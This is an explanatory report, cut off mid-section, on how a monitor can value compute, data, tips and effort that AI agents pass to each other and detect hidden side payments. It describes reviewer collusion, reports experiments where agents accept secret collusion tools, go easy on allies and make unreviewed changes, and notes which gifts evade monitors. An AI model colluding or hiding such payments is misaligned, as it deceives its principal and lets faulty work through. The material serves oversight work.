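# Valuing compute, data, effort and information that AI agents give each other, and detecting hidden payments among them

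## Why agents might pay each other in goods instead of money

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Most are now large language models with access to tools. Companies run them in groups in which, for example, one agent writes code, another reviews it, and a third runs experiments. Economists call the person or organisation that agents work for the *principal*. Collusion is cooperation between agents that serves their own ends at the principal's expense. A principal cannot read everything its agents send each other, so it may appoint a *monitor*, either a person or another program, to check what they exchange.

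Collusion often needs a side payment, because an agent that hides a colleague's error runs a risk and may want something in return. A *side payment* is something that one agent gives another, outside the arrangements the principal set, in return for a *favour* such as a lenient review or a concealed error. Many agents have no money, and a principal can log every payment made by those that do. However, agents often have spare computing time, data, knowledge and the ability to work. A transfer of any of these is an *in-kind transfer*. Such goods frequently have no market price, so a monitor who sees a transfer may still be unable to tell whether it was part of a fair trade or a disguised bribe.

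### A coder and its reviewer

Suppose a company runs two agents. Agent A writes code, and agent B reviews that code before release. B also has research tasks of its own. Over a few weeks A gives B four things:

- 40 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that do most AI computation), which the company had assigned to A and which A was leaving idle
- a dataset that A cleaned for its own use
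- a tip about which of several approaches to B's problem works
- extra care on one of B's subtasks, which A happens to handle.

B gives A a small script. B also keeps approving A's code.

This exchange may be innocent. In that case, the GPU-hours would have gone to waste, a second copy of the dataset costs nothing, the tip saves the company from paying for the same dead end twice, and B approves A's code because the code is good. Most companies would be pleased with that. But the exchange could also be a hidden payment, where the script is only a token return, B really repays A by repeatedly approving its code, and the code ships with faults that B noticed.

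A complete log of transfers would look the same in both cases, because the cases differ in what B would have done without the gifts, which no log records. The agents also don't need to have made an explicit deal. B may have grown lenient towards a useful colleague, which hurts the company just as much and leaves even less for a monitor to find.

### Tirole on hidden transfers

Economists have long studied this problem in human organisations. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed a hierarchy made up of a principal, a supervisor who can see the work, and a worker who does it. In the running example, B is the supervisor and A is the worker. Tirole's example is a production engineer who counts the faulty pieces in a sample of a worker's output and reports the number to a principal who cannot judge quality in time to base pay on it.

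Suppose the principal can see every transfer between the worker and the engineer. The principal then pays the engineer a fixed wage, whatever the report says. The engineer gains nothing by lying, so the principal learns what the engineer knows and can pay the worker less when faults are common, which gives the worker a reason to take care. Now suppose the worker can pass the engineer something that the principal cannot see or cannot act on. The worker gains from a clean report, the engineer loses nothing by writing one, and the two can split the gain, so every report comes back clean. The engineer is then useless as a supervisor, and the principal would do better not to hire one.

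Tirole deliberately chose an extreme case in which the principal observes only that the pieces arrived. If some later outcome correlates with quality, the principal can tie the supervisor's reward to it and recover part of the loss. For a code reviewer, that outcome might be the bugs found after release, though these appear late and an honest reviewer would have missed some of them too.

Tirole argues that most hidden transfers in practice take forms other than money, because money is conspicuous, though his model treats them as money for convenience. A contractor who pays an official, or a doctoral student who hands cash to an adviser, creates evidence of a deal. His examples of hidden transfers are workers who spare their foreman strikes and complaints, defence contractors who hire the civil servants they used to deal with, and doctoral students who do research for their advisers.

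Tirole's second point, which matters more to a monitor, is that the principal may see a transfer and still be unable to use it as evidence, because it might have been justified. A defence contractor can always say that it hired the official for his talent, and sometimes this will be true. "Hidden" in Tirole's sense therefore includes visible transfers whose purpose nobody can prove. A's 40 GPU-hours are hidden in this sense because, although the company's own scheduler recorded them, A can plausibly explain that they were idle.

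No court will enforce a bargain of this kind. Tirole thinks such bargains hold mainly because the parties deal with each other repeatedly, so each has future dealings to lose. In short relationships, a sense of honour or social custom may enforce them instead. So although the parties learn more about each other in a long working relationship, they can also collude more easily, which is one argument for rotating partners.

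The evidence for this is thin by the standards of later economics, and Tirole calls it casual empiricism. He relies on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen sided with their workers and told their superiors little. These examples make the mechanism believable, but they do not show how common hidden transfers are or how much they are worth.

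### Collusion by exchange of favours

Most of the formal models that followed kept money as the means of payment and added a cost for secrecy. In that literature a bribe of size *b* is worth

b / (1 + λ)

to the person who receives it. The term λ (lambda) stands for the transaction cost of the illegal deal, such as the trouble of disguise and the risk of discovery. This cost eats up a share λ / (1 + λ) of the bribe. When λ is zero, a bribe of 100 is worth 100. When λ is 0.25 it is worth 80, and when λ is 4 it is worth 20. As λ grows without limit the bribe becomes worthless, however large it is.

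*An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations* (Leppamaki, 1997) considers the two extremes of this formula. If the principal monitors money perfectly, λ is infinite for bribes and nobody offers one. An exchange of favours has a λ of zero, because nothing has to move from one party to the other. So a principal who succeeds in controlling money prevents bribes but still leaves agents able to exchange favours.

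The favours in Leppamaki's model are of one particular kind, and it helps to see how they work. A supervisor and a worker each have a production task, and each knows privately whether that task is easy or hard. The cost of a task is c = θ − e, where θ is its inherent difficulty and *e* is the effort that goes into it. Someone with an easy task can pass it off as a hard one, reach the expected cost with less effort, and keep the difference. Economists call this gain an informational rent. Here it equals

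Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δθ)

where ψ is the burden of effort, *e* is the effort the principal asks of someone with a hard task, and Δθ is the gap in difficulty between hard and easy.

Sometimes the two agents also learn whether each other's tasks are easy. If either honestly reported that the other's task was easy, the other would lose its rent. When both know that both tasks are easy, they can agree to say nothing, and each keeps its rent, Φ(e). The principal cannot tell whether they are hiding what they know or don't know anything. To prevent the deal, the principal has to pay each agent as much for reporting as it would have earned by staying silent.

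Such favours require little from the giver, but they are inflexible. The swap works only when both parties have something to hide at the same time and each learns the other's situation. The probability of this is p²l², where *p* is the chance that a task is easy and *l* is the chance that one party learns the other's situation. If both chances are one half, the values Leppamaki uses to compare organisations, the swap works one time in sixteen. A money bribe would work more often, because someone with a secret can buy silence from someone who has none.

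Leppamaki finds no collusion when the supervisor reports on the worker and nobody reports on the supervisor, because the worker has no favour to return. Similarly, the reviewer B reviews the coder A, but A does not review B, so A would have nothing to offer if silence were the only thing they could trade. A can instead offer the GPU-hours, the dataset, the tip or the careful work. Tirole listed transfers of this kind, which Leppamaki's formal model leaves out.

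How far the model carries over to AI agents depends on its assumptions, some of which travel better than others.

Perfect monitoring of money is more plausible for AI agents than for people, because an agent may have no account of its own, or all its payments may pass through the principal's ledger.

*Costless favours* are plausible when the favour is silence, but much less so when it is goods. The thesis does not apply the formula to goods, but it can be extended to them. If a gift costs A an amount *g* and is worth *v* to B, then v = g/(1 + λ), so λ = g/v − 1. Careful work that costs A 100 and is worth 80 to B has a λ of 0.25, the same as a moderately risky bribe. Idle GPU-hours that cost A 5 and are worth 50 to B have a λ of −0.9. No cash bribe could have a λ that low, because cash cannot gain value when it is transferred. The GPU transfer creates wealth, so two honest agents would make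 it too, which makes it good cover for dishonest ones.

*Enforcement* takes almost no effort in the model, because both parties keep silent at the same time and both lose if either talks. It is harder for A and B because A's gifts come before B's approvals, so A has to rely on repeated dealings or on B being disposed to reciprocate.

The model also assumes that each party can hide what it knows about the other but cannot fabricate it, and that each cares about its own income. The second assumption is the weakest for AI, because a language model earns no wage. The nearest thing it has to income is success at its assigned task, or a high score on whatever measure its developers trained it to satisfy. Compute, data, information and help all make success more likely, so an agent that pursues its task hard enough might value them much as a worker values pay, though whether current models do is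 an empirical question.

### The four goods compared

A's four gifts differ in ways that affect both how useful they are as payment and how much of them a monitor can see.

| Good | Does giving use it up? | Can the receiver copy it? | What can the monitor observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes. An hour that B uses is an hour that A cannot, though an idle hour expires anyway | No | Usually the amount, the time and the user, from scheduler logs |
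| Dataset | No. A keeps the original | Yes, at almost no cost | The movement of the file; its usefulness to B much less easily |
| Information (the tip) | No, though A may lose an advantage by sharing it | Yes | Only what passes through channels the monitor reads, and one sentence may be enough |
| Careful work | Yes. It takes time and computation that A could spend elsewhere | No, though B can copy the finished product | The finished work, but not how careful A would have been otherwise |

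Compute is easier to trace than data, effort or information, because it comes in units and the machines that supply it keep records. An agent that wants to hide a payment therefore has a reason to use one of the other three.

A can clean one dataset and use it to bribe twenty reviewers, since the twentieth copy takes no more effort to make than the second. A limit on A's budget would therefore restrain gifts of compute but not gifts of data. Tips can be copied just as easily, and they are harder to spot because A can include one as a single line in a legitimate message about something else.

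Payment in careful work is hard for a monitor to detect for a different reason. The payment is the difference between the care agent A takes on a subtask for its reviewer, B, and the care it would have taken otherwise, and the monitor can observe only the first. If A does B's subtask well, A may do good work for everyone, or it may do sloppy work for everyone except B. In the second case B receives only ordinary diligence, and the other agents are harmed because they receive less.

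### What AI agents have done so far

The experiments of 2026 bear on this question in several ways but do not test it directly. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models a secret advantage in four-player games and recorded whether they took it. The advantage was either a private channel to one partner or a strategic hint for the pair, and the standard offer stated that it was secret and unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. When the offer described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, those two accepted between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the tool. Four more recent frontier models also accepted under neutral wording.

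In one of the games, a player lays cards face down and claims what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Small open-weight models with a private channel told each other their hands and promised to let each other's bluffs pass. Their rate of challenges fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score roughly tripled. This resembles a lenient review, because agents whose role included checking claims did so less often for an ally. However, the experimenters supplied the channel and suggested the cooperation, and neither partner had to give up anything of value to get the other's help.

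Agents also make offers in kind when nobody suggests them. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated a workplace in which personal agents divide up tasks for their employees, and two of the agents want the same assignment. Some agents promised the rival's employee something in return for the assignment, such as help with a review or the handover of a project. No one had told them to bargain, and the employees had not approved the promises. These promises are much less serious than buying a reviewer's silence, but in both cases an agent offers something other than money in return for cooperation.

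A generous, one-sided transfer between AI agents is weak evidence of a side payment, because agents readily help each other without getting anything in return. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) paired two coding agents, one of which owned files that the other needed to change. Such changes were supposed to go through a reviewer, but the experimenters made the reviewer unavailable. In 58.8% of runs on the main benchmark, the owner made at least one such change for the other agent without review. The agents shared no reward, and the owner never needed the other agent's files, so it could not expect the same kind of help in return. Such help can still be harmful. On tasks where the obvious change would break another team's service, 43.7% of the help did damage that a safe alternative would have avoided.

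Choudhury and colleagues also varied how many turns the helper had for each task, using one model, GPT-6-Luna. It helped on 86% of tasks at 15 turns and 43% at 8 turns. At 4 turns it never helped, though it still finished its own work. For that model, giving away a scarce resource would therefore be more surprising than giving away a spare one, and more worth a monitor's time. However, this signal is fragile, since adding an instruction to help where possible raised the rate at 4 turns to 87%.

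Agents have also shared information outside small laboratory games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in an incident at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents under test sent each other over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. They were sharing in pursuit of a common aim, which is not in itself evidence of payment.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether one AI agent will give another compute, data or effort in return for a favour, though a few come close. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), language-model reviewers belong to rings of five and may give an ally's paper the top score, with a 1% chance of an audit. In a pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), an auditor asks an agent whether its partner sent over its log, and the partner loses 10 points if the answer is no. In both designs, the favour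 is a false report that helps an ally, which is closer to the silence in Leppamaki's model than to a gift of compute or data. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a model acting as an auditor receives a message from a partner or a chief financial officer urging it to change its estimate, and some versions add an inducement. This is closer to a bribe, but the message is scripted, so no second AI agent has to decide whether the favour is worth what it would have to give up.

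## Recording transfers and deciding what counts as a fair exchange

A monitor needs a record of transfers before it can value any of them. Each entry should name the giver, the receiver, the good, the quantity and the time. It should also give the agents' stated purpose, whatever the giver visibly received in return, and any decision that one agent is due to make about the other. The entry for A's gift of compute might look like this:

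| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Giver and receiver | A to B | Scheduler |
| Good and quantity | 40 GPU-hours | Scheduler |
| Time | Three nights in the first week of March | Scheduler |
| Stated purpose | B's experiments; the hours were idle | A |
| Visible return | One short script | A and B, with a copy in shared storage |
| Pending decisions | B has two of A's code changes to review | Review queue |

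The last column matters because A and B can slant what they write about purpose and return, but they cannot change the number of hours unless they can edit the scheduler's records. The monitor should take pending decisions from the review queue for the same reason.

A transfer that isn't linked to any decision may still be payment for a later one. A might help B in March and submit its worst code in May, so the monitor has to keep old entries and link new decisions to them.

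Of A's four gifts, only the compute and the dataset would produce entries automatically. Someone would have to spot the tip in a message and add it by hand, and the extra care would not appear at all. The record also omits transfers through any channel the principal doesn't know about, such as the unsanctioned board in the OpenAI incident.

### Giver's cost, receiver's value and the fair range

To judge whether an exchange was fair, the monitor has to estimate what the good was worth to each side. The *giver's cost*, *c*, is what the giver forgoes by making the transfer, including the best other use of the good. If A could have run a useful test on its 40 GPU-hours, the lost test counts toward *c*, even though A never paid for the hours. The *receiver's value*, *v*, is how much better off the transfer makes the receiver than its best alternative would. Often that alternative is to get the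 same good elsewhere, at its *replacement cost*, *r*.

Replacement cost puts a ceiling on receiver's value. Suppose the hours would improve B's research by an amount *u* = 80, and B could have rented the same hours for 50. Without A's help, B would have rented them and come out 30 ahead. With A's help it comes out 80 ahead, so the transfer is worth 50 to B. If renting had cost more than 80, B would have gone without, and the transfer would be worth the full 80. In general,

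v = min(u, r)

If the hours cost A 5, then A gains from any price above 5 and B gains from any price below 50. The *fair range* is the set of prices *p* that leave neither side worse off:

c ≤ p ≤ v

Two honest traders might settle anywhere in this range, depending on how hard each bargains. A monitor also estimates *c* and *v* with some error, so the spread of values it cannot rule out, called the *valuation gap*, is wider than the fair range.

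B gives A a script in return instead of money, so the monitor has to value the script too. A transfer looks suspicious from the record alone only when the visible return is worth less to the giver than what it gave up to make the transfer. A then appears to have made itself worse off, and the reason must lie outside the record. The reason could be a favour, but it could also be a mistake, an instruction from the principal or simple helpfulness.

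Suppose the script is worth 6 to A and took B 2 to write. A gains 1 and B gains 48. An honest A might accept these lopsided terms because it had almost no other use for the hours. The *overpayment*, the part of a transfer that the visible return does not explain, is zero if the monitor values the hours at A's cost and 44 if it values them at what they were worth to B. The test cannot distinguish between these two readings.

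A dishonest giver can therefore transfer up to v − c in hidden value and still pass the test. This amount can be large when a good takes few resources to provide but is valuable to the receiver. For example, A gives up almost nothing by copying its dataset for B, so nearly any return is enough to compensate A, even if the data saves B a month of work.

The test works much better on wasteful gifts. In the earlier example, careful work costs A 100 and is worth 80 to B, so no price would suit both sides and two honest traders would not have made the exchange. The cost of secrecy from the previous section, λ = c/v − 1, gives the same result, because a fair range exists only when λ is zero or negative.

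Presents between people are often wasteful in this sense. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, asked students what their holiday gifts had cost and what the gifts were worth to them apart from sentiment. He estimated that gift-giving destroyed between a tenth and a third of the gifts' value, or a λ of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. A monitor that checked ordinary presents against the giver's cost would flag most of them as needing an explanation, which would usually be friendship. It would flag fewer gifts of idle compute and copied data, because these often gain value when they change hands.

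Unlike independent traders, A and B also work for the same company, so an agent that asks for no return may simply be doing what its principal wants. A monitor that checked only whether each transfer benefits the principal would clear the GPU-hours even if they were a bribe, because the hours may be put to good use and the harm comes from the faulty code that B approves. The fair-exchange standard is more useful here because it draws attention to value that nobody has accounted for.

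### How tax authorities price dealings between related companies

Tax authorities have faced a similar problem for decades. Two companies in the same group can trade with each other at whatever price they like. If a subsidiary in a high-tax country overpays one in a low-tax country, the group shifts profit to where it is taxed less. The tax authority sees the payment and has to decide how much of it was for the goods.

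Tax authorities in most countries apply the *arm's-length principle*, taxing each company as though it had dealt with its affiliates on the terms that independent companies would have agreed. The OECD's *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022), which most countries broadly follow, explain that the aim is to remove the effect of the special relationship on each company's profits. Similarly, a monitor tries to work out what A and B would have exchanged if B had no decisions to make about A's code.

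The most direct way to find an arm's-length price is to look at what unrelated parties paid for the same thing, which is called the *comparable uncontrolled price* method. For the GPU-hours, the monitor could check what A received for similar hours from an agent that never reviews A's work. The terms have to match too, because 40 hours that A may reclaim at any moment are worth less than 40 guaranteed ones. An analyst can often adjust for small differences of this kind. The method fails when nothing similar has been traded, which is likely for a dataset that A cleaned for its own purposes.

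*Cost plus* starts from the supplier's cost and adds the markup that independent suppliers earn on similar work. If a subtask costs A 100 in computation and the usual markup is 10%, the price is 110. This suits routine services with good cost records. It is little help in pricing A's tip, which took one sentence to write and might save B a week. The analyst would also have to decide whether to count the time A spent learning what it passed on.

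The *transactional net margin* method compares a company's profit from dealing with its affiliates, as a share of its sales, costs or assets, with the profit of similar independent companies. It does not price individual goods. If independent distributors keep 5% of sales as profit and a distributor supplied by its affiliate keeps 1%, it may be paying the affiliate too much. A monitor could similarly check whether B achieves far more with its official budget than similar agents do. This would catch help that was never logged, but B might just be good at its job. The result depends heavily on which companies or agents the analyst treats as similar, and is worthless if that choice is poor.

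A *profit split* adds the two companies' profits together and divides the total according to what each contributed. In one version, each company first receives a normal return for its routine work. If the joint profit is 100 and the routine returns are 10 and 20, 70 is left to divide. A 60:40 split of that remainder gives the companies totals of 52 and 48. The method suits joint projects in which both sides supply something unique, but the analyst needs both sets of accounts and has to justify the 60:40 ratio, because no market sets it.

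These methods give values in different parts of the fair range. Cost plus gives a figure near the bottom because it starts from the giver's cost. A profit split gives one somewhere in the middle because it divides the gains from trade. A comparable price is what some other pair agreed on, and an honest A and B might have settled on a different one. Two sound methods can therefore give different answers for an exchange that involves no bribe.

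Tax authorities also have an easier task in one respect. Most can correct a price without showing that anyone meant to avoid tax, so their work ends once they have a reasonable figure. A monitor that finds an uneven exchange still has to investigate what the agent that gave more got in return for the excess.

### Using later results to judge an earlier price

All of these methods fail for some goods. A new invention may have no comparable, a cost unrelated to its value, and no reliable forecast of what it will earn. The OECD calls such goods *hard-to-value intangibles*. Regfollower, a tax news service, defines these as intangibles that lack reliable comparables when they change hands and whose future income or valuation assumptions are uncertain. A's tip would fit this definition well, and its dataset might too.

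The OECD adopted a special approach to these goods in 2015 and followed it with guidance for tax authorities (OECD, 2018). An authority may treat the intangible's later earnings as presumptive evidence about its original price, so the evidence counts against the company unless the company can rebut it. BDO (2017), an accounting network, says the approach protects authorities because a company usually knows much more about its own invention than they do. A and B similarly know more than their monitor about how useful a tip is likely to be.

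Under the rules, the company can defend itself by producing its original forecast and showing that it gave sensible weight to what it could have foreseen. The Kluwer International Tax Blog (2017) also describes two tolerances for small errors. One applies when the difference would change the payment by no more than 20%, and the other when the forecast results are within 20% of the actual ones.

The weakness of this approach is that later results depend on luck as well as on whether the exchange was fair. Suppose A's tip has a one-in-ten chance of saving B 1,000 and otherwise saves nothing. The tip is worth 100 before anyone tries it, so the exchange is fair if B gives A something worth 100 in return. But if the tip works, A appears to have handed over 1,000 for a tenth of its value, and if it fails, B appears to have given 100 for nothing. A 20% tolerance doesn't help, because both results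 fall far outside it.

A successful tip is still some evidence of a hidden payment. Imagine a corrupt version of the deal in which A knows that the tip has an even chance of working, so that it is worth 500, and still asks for only 100. Success is five times as likely in the corrupt version as in the honest one. If the monitor starts out thinking that 1 deal in 20 is corrupt, a success should raise its estimate to

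5 / (5 + 19) ≈ 21%

About four in five successful deals would therefore be honest ones that happened to turn out well. If a monitor accused A whenever a tip succeeded, most of its accusations would be false, and agents would learn to stop sharing risky but useful ideas.

Luck matters less over many transfers, as the later section on testing discusses. For a single transfer, the best remedy is a forecast made at the time. Before B acts on the tip, A and B could record the benefit they expect. The monitor can then judge whether the forecast was reasonable given what the agents knew, instead of whether it came true. The agents may understate the forecast to hide a payment, but the monitor can check it against their other messages.

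### Canada v GlaxoSmithKline

In the early 1990s, Glaxo Canada sold the ulcer drug Zantac. It bought the active ingredient, ranitidine, from Adechsa, a Swiss company in the same group. Two Canadian makers of generic copies, Apotex and Novopharm, bought ranitidine from unrelated suppliers for much less. The prices per kilogram, in Canadian dollars, appear in the Tax Court of Canada's *GlaxoSmithKline Inc. v. Her Majesty the Queen* (2008):

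| Year | Glaxo Canada | Generic companies | Glaxo's price as a multiple of the highest generic price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1,512 | $292–304 | 5.0 |
| 1991 | $1,575 | $244–289 | 5.4 |
| 1992 | $1,635 | $220–253 | 6.5 |
| 1993 | $1,651 | $194–248 | 6.7 |

The tax minister decided that Glaxo Canada had overpaid to move profit abroad, and added $51 million to its income for the four years, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court sides with GlaxoSmithKline in tax battle with Ottawa* (2012). The group had a motive, since the ranitidine came from a factory in Singapore with a ten-year tax holiday. A memo by the group's tax controller listed making as much profit as possible in Singapore as the first part of its strategy. The judge saw nothing wrong with this aim, and it did not determine the right price.

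If Glaxo Canada had bought only a chemical, the fair range would have been far below what it paid. The factory's gross profit was around 90%, so making the ranitidine cost about a tenth of the price it charged Adechsa. The group had also sold ranitidine to an Indian company for US$225 a kilogram, which suggests that it cost less than that to make. The replacement cost was also lower than what Glaxo Canada paid. In 1988 a Toronto manufacturer had offered it ranitidine for $350 to $400 a kilogram, plus a one-time payment of $240,000 for research, and Glaxo Canada was soon paying its affiliate about four times as much per kilogram.

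Glaxo Canada turned the offer down. Its president testified that the company marketed Glaxo's own ranitidine as superior, and that buying from a supplier its rivals could also use would have undermined this claim. But he had also written at the time that a purchase at the lower price "could jeopardize transfer pricing on a much larger scale."

The Tax Court chose the generic companies as the comparison. One witness testified that "Ranitidine is ranitidine is ranitidine," and Glaxo accepted that the generic version was chemically equivalent. The judge set the reasonable price at the highest generic price plus $25 for granulation, a processing step the generic companies' ranitidine had not gone through. For 1993, this would allow at most $273 of the $1,651.

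The dispute came to depend on a second contract, a licence to Glaxo Canada from its parent, Glaxo Group. Glaxo Canada paid a royalty of 6% of net sales and received technical help, marketing support, registration documents, access to new drugs and the right to use the Zantac name. The licence also required it to buy ranitidine from a source the group approved. Glaxo argued that its payments for ranitidine were partly for the licence's benefits, since no independent company could have sold Zantac without them.

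The group's pricing method gave this argument some support. The group used the *resale price* method, which works backwards from what the buyer can charge its own customers. Distributors kept about 60% of the price of the finished drug, and the rest went to the group through the price of ranitidine, a royalty or both. In most countries where Glaxo used independent distributors, the rights came with the ranitidine and the group waived any separate royalty.

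The Tax Court nevertheless treated the contracts separately. Its judge accepted that a 40% share for the group might be reasonable overall, but thought the only issue was the price of ranitidine. He also worried that any multinational could avoid the arm's-length test by requiring its subsidiaries to buy from approved sources and then claiming that no outside price was comparable.

In *GlaxoSmithKline Inc. v. Her Majesty the Queen* (2010), the Federal Court of Appeal reversed this decision. It held that the judge should have considered everything an independent buyer in Glaxo Canada's position would have thought relevant, including the licence. The Supreme Court agreed in 2012. It found that Glaxo Canada seemed to be paying for some of the licence rights through the price of ranitidine, and that generic prices were not a suitable guide unless adjusted (CHEManager, 2012). Seward (2012), in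 *The Big Picture*, quotes the Court's view that a price should be accepted if it falls within a reasonable range.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Tax Court without finding that Glaxo's own price was in that range. As Seward points out, it also left open how much of the price, if any, was for intellectual property. The parties settled on confidential terms in January 2015, before the rehearing, so no court decided what a kilogram of ranitidine was worth when it came with the right to sell Zantac.

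Independent European distributors might have supplied the answer, because they bought ranitidine together with similar rights. Glaxo said they paid between $962 and $2,642 a kilogram, which would make the Canadian price look normal. But these figures left out discounts, free goods and lump sums that the group had given several of them. In Austria, the group paid an allowance into a Singapore bank account and did not tell the Austrian government, because a lower price for ranitidine would have lowered the price the government allowed for the drug. The Tax Court was not satisfied that it knew what the distributors had really paid. A monitor that compares A and B with other agents could have the same problem if those agents also receive hidden returns.

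The case suggests that a monitor should value linked transfers together, even when they involve different parties. Glaxo Canada paid Adechsa, but much of what it got in return came from Glaxo Group. Similarly, A might give compute to a third agent that then helps B, and a record of only the direct exchanges between A and B would show nothing unusual.

Bundling also gives dishonest agents an excuse, as the Tax Court judge feared. If A seems to have given B too many GPU-hours for one script, A can say that they were also in return for B's general advice. The monitor can make this excuse harder to use by requiring agents to declare, when they make a transfer, everything it is in exchange for. Glaxo had a record of this kind in the licence it signed in 1988, before the years in dispute. The monitor can also check whether other agents give anything in return for the same advice.

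Even with a full record, the monitor may find that the item missing from the bundle is the favour itself. Glaxo Canada and A each gave more than the visible return would justify, and both exchanges make sense once the analyst adds what else the giver received. Glaxo Canada received the right to sell a famous drug, while A may have received B's approval of faulty code. The monitor can use valuation to estimate how much is missing from the record, but needs evidence about B's reviews to find out whether A gave more in exchange for them.

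## Valuing compute

Compute is the easiest of A's four gifts to price, because the scheduler already logs the quantity and many companies rent out the same chips. A monitor can put a market price on A's 40 GPU-hours, which it cannot do for a tip or a carefully finished subtask. However, the market price is only what B would have paid elsewhere. A may have given up far less than that if the chips were idle, or more if it had urgent work waiting. And if B could find nothing to rent, the hours may have been worth much more to B than their market price.

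### The rental market in late 2026

Companies rent AI chips from large cloud providers, such as Amazon and Google, or from *neoclouds*, smaller firms that specialise in renting out chips. Prices are usually per GPU-hour, but Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* explains that GPU-hours are not perfectly interchangeable because the chips, servers, locations and rental periods differ. Many buyers find capacity through informal brokers who advertise on WhatsApp and Telegram, and the prices of these deals rarely become public.

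The price of compute depends heavily on the chip model. Nvidia's H100 is older but still widely used, and the B200 and B300 are newer and faster. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave separate prices for completed and advertised H100 rentals. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave inferred prices for the newer chips. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported a lower B300 price from an index run by the startup Liquid Compute.

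| Chip | Dollars per GPU-hour | Date (2026) | Kind of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.74 | 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals | EconoTimes |
| H100 | 3.53 | 12–18 October | Median of 36 advertised rates (provisional) | EconoTimes |
| B200 | 9.52 | 28 November | Implied | EconoTimes |
| B300 | 10.85 | 28 November | Implied | EconoTimes |
| B300 | 7.72 | End of October | Liquid Compute index | The Business Times |

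At these prices, 40 GPU-hours could be worth $110 on an H100 or $434 on a B300, so the monitor should record the chip model as well as the number of hours. Even for the same chip, two indices can disagree widely. The B300 figure implies a price of $10.85 per GPU-hour, about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's B300 price, which fell to $7.19 within weeks. The dates differ slightly, but both measures were falling, so timing alone probably does not explain the gap.

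The price of compute also depends on the length of the rental. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most rentals are contracts of at least six months, at privately negotiated prices. Providers also sell hours on demand, with no commitment, usually at a fixed price that they change only occasionally. When demand rises, the chips sell out before providers raise the posted price.

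Several companies now publish prices that take some of these differences into account. S&P Global Energy, which publishes benchmark oil and gas prices under the name Platts, launched 16 daily compute prices for the United States in late 2026. They cover on-demand and interruptible service on four Nvidia chips, and are quoted per GPU-hour or per million tokens of model output. SMM (2026), a metals-pricing firm, announced separate price series for on-demand, interruptible, one-year and three-year terms in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines cloud and marketplace prices with surveys of contract prices into a single hourly figure for each chip.

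A futures market would add public prices for compute in later months. CME Group (2026), a derivatives exchange operator, planned to launch two contracts on 5 October, each for a month's rent of an H100 or a B200. The launch depended on a review by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) reported that the CFTC asked in August for comments on how exchanges should list such contracts. CME's head complained about the long review while Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026).

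Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME did not get approval in time for its October date. On 29 October, Srinivasan (2026) wrote in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and that exchanges were still preparing to launch. Compute futures do trade on an exchange in Bermuda. Even a busy futures market would be only a rough guide to the value of A's gift, because a month of continuous rental is a different product from 40 hours spread over three nights.

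### Rent, electricity and the shadow price

Suppose A's chips are H100s. At the price of completed rentals on 16 October, the hours would rent for

40 × $2.74 = $109.60

or about $110. The advertised median would make it $141. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, so B might have had to pay something closer to the advertised price for only 40 hours. The calculations below use $110.

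If the chips were idle, A's gift cost much less than that. The company has already paid for the chips, and lending them to B does not change what it paid. The main extra cost is electricity. Suppose a busy H100, together with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1 kilowatt more than an idle one, and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The gift then costs

40 hours × 1 kW × $0.10 = $4

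These are round numbers, but doubling both would raise the cost to only $16. A may not pay even that if the company pays for electricity centrally.

This calculation also works for chips on a long lease, because the company owes the rent whether or not anyone uses them. It fails if the company rents by the hour and A could have returned the chips, or if A could have sublet them. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters who split up their clusters and sublet the parts. If A had permission to sublet, its cost would be close to $110, leaving almost no gap between the giver's cost and the receiver's value.

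Most agents cannot sublet their employer's chips, so the best other use of an hour is usually another job inside the company. Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its *shadow price*. For compute, the shadow price is what one more GPU-hour would be worth to the best job still waiting. For example, suppose a company has 100 GPU-hours available tonight and three jobs that could use them:

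- a 60-hour job worth $9 an hour
- a 40-hour job worth $5 an hour
- a 20-hour job worth $3 an hour.

The company should run the $9 and $5 jobs, which together fill the night. An extra hour would go to the remaining job, so the shadow price is $3. Without that job, an extra hour would be worth nothing, and lending one out would cost only the electricity.

A company that could rent and sublet chips freely would keep its shadow price near the market price. It would rent more chips whenever its waiting jobs were worth more than the rent, and sublet some whenever its jobs were worth less. But budgets and long contracts limit how much a company can adjust, and sometimes no chips are available to rent. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. A company with urgent jobs could then have had a shadow price far above any posted rate.

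### Estimating the shadow price from queue logs

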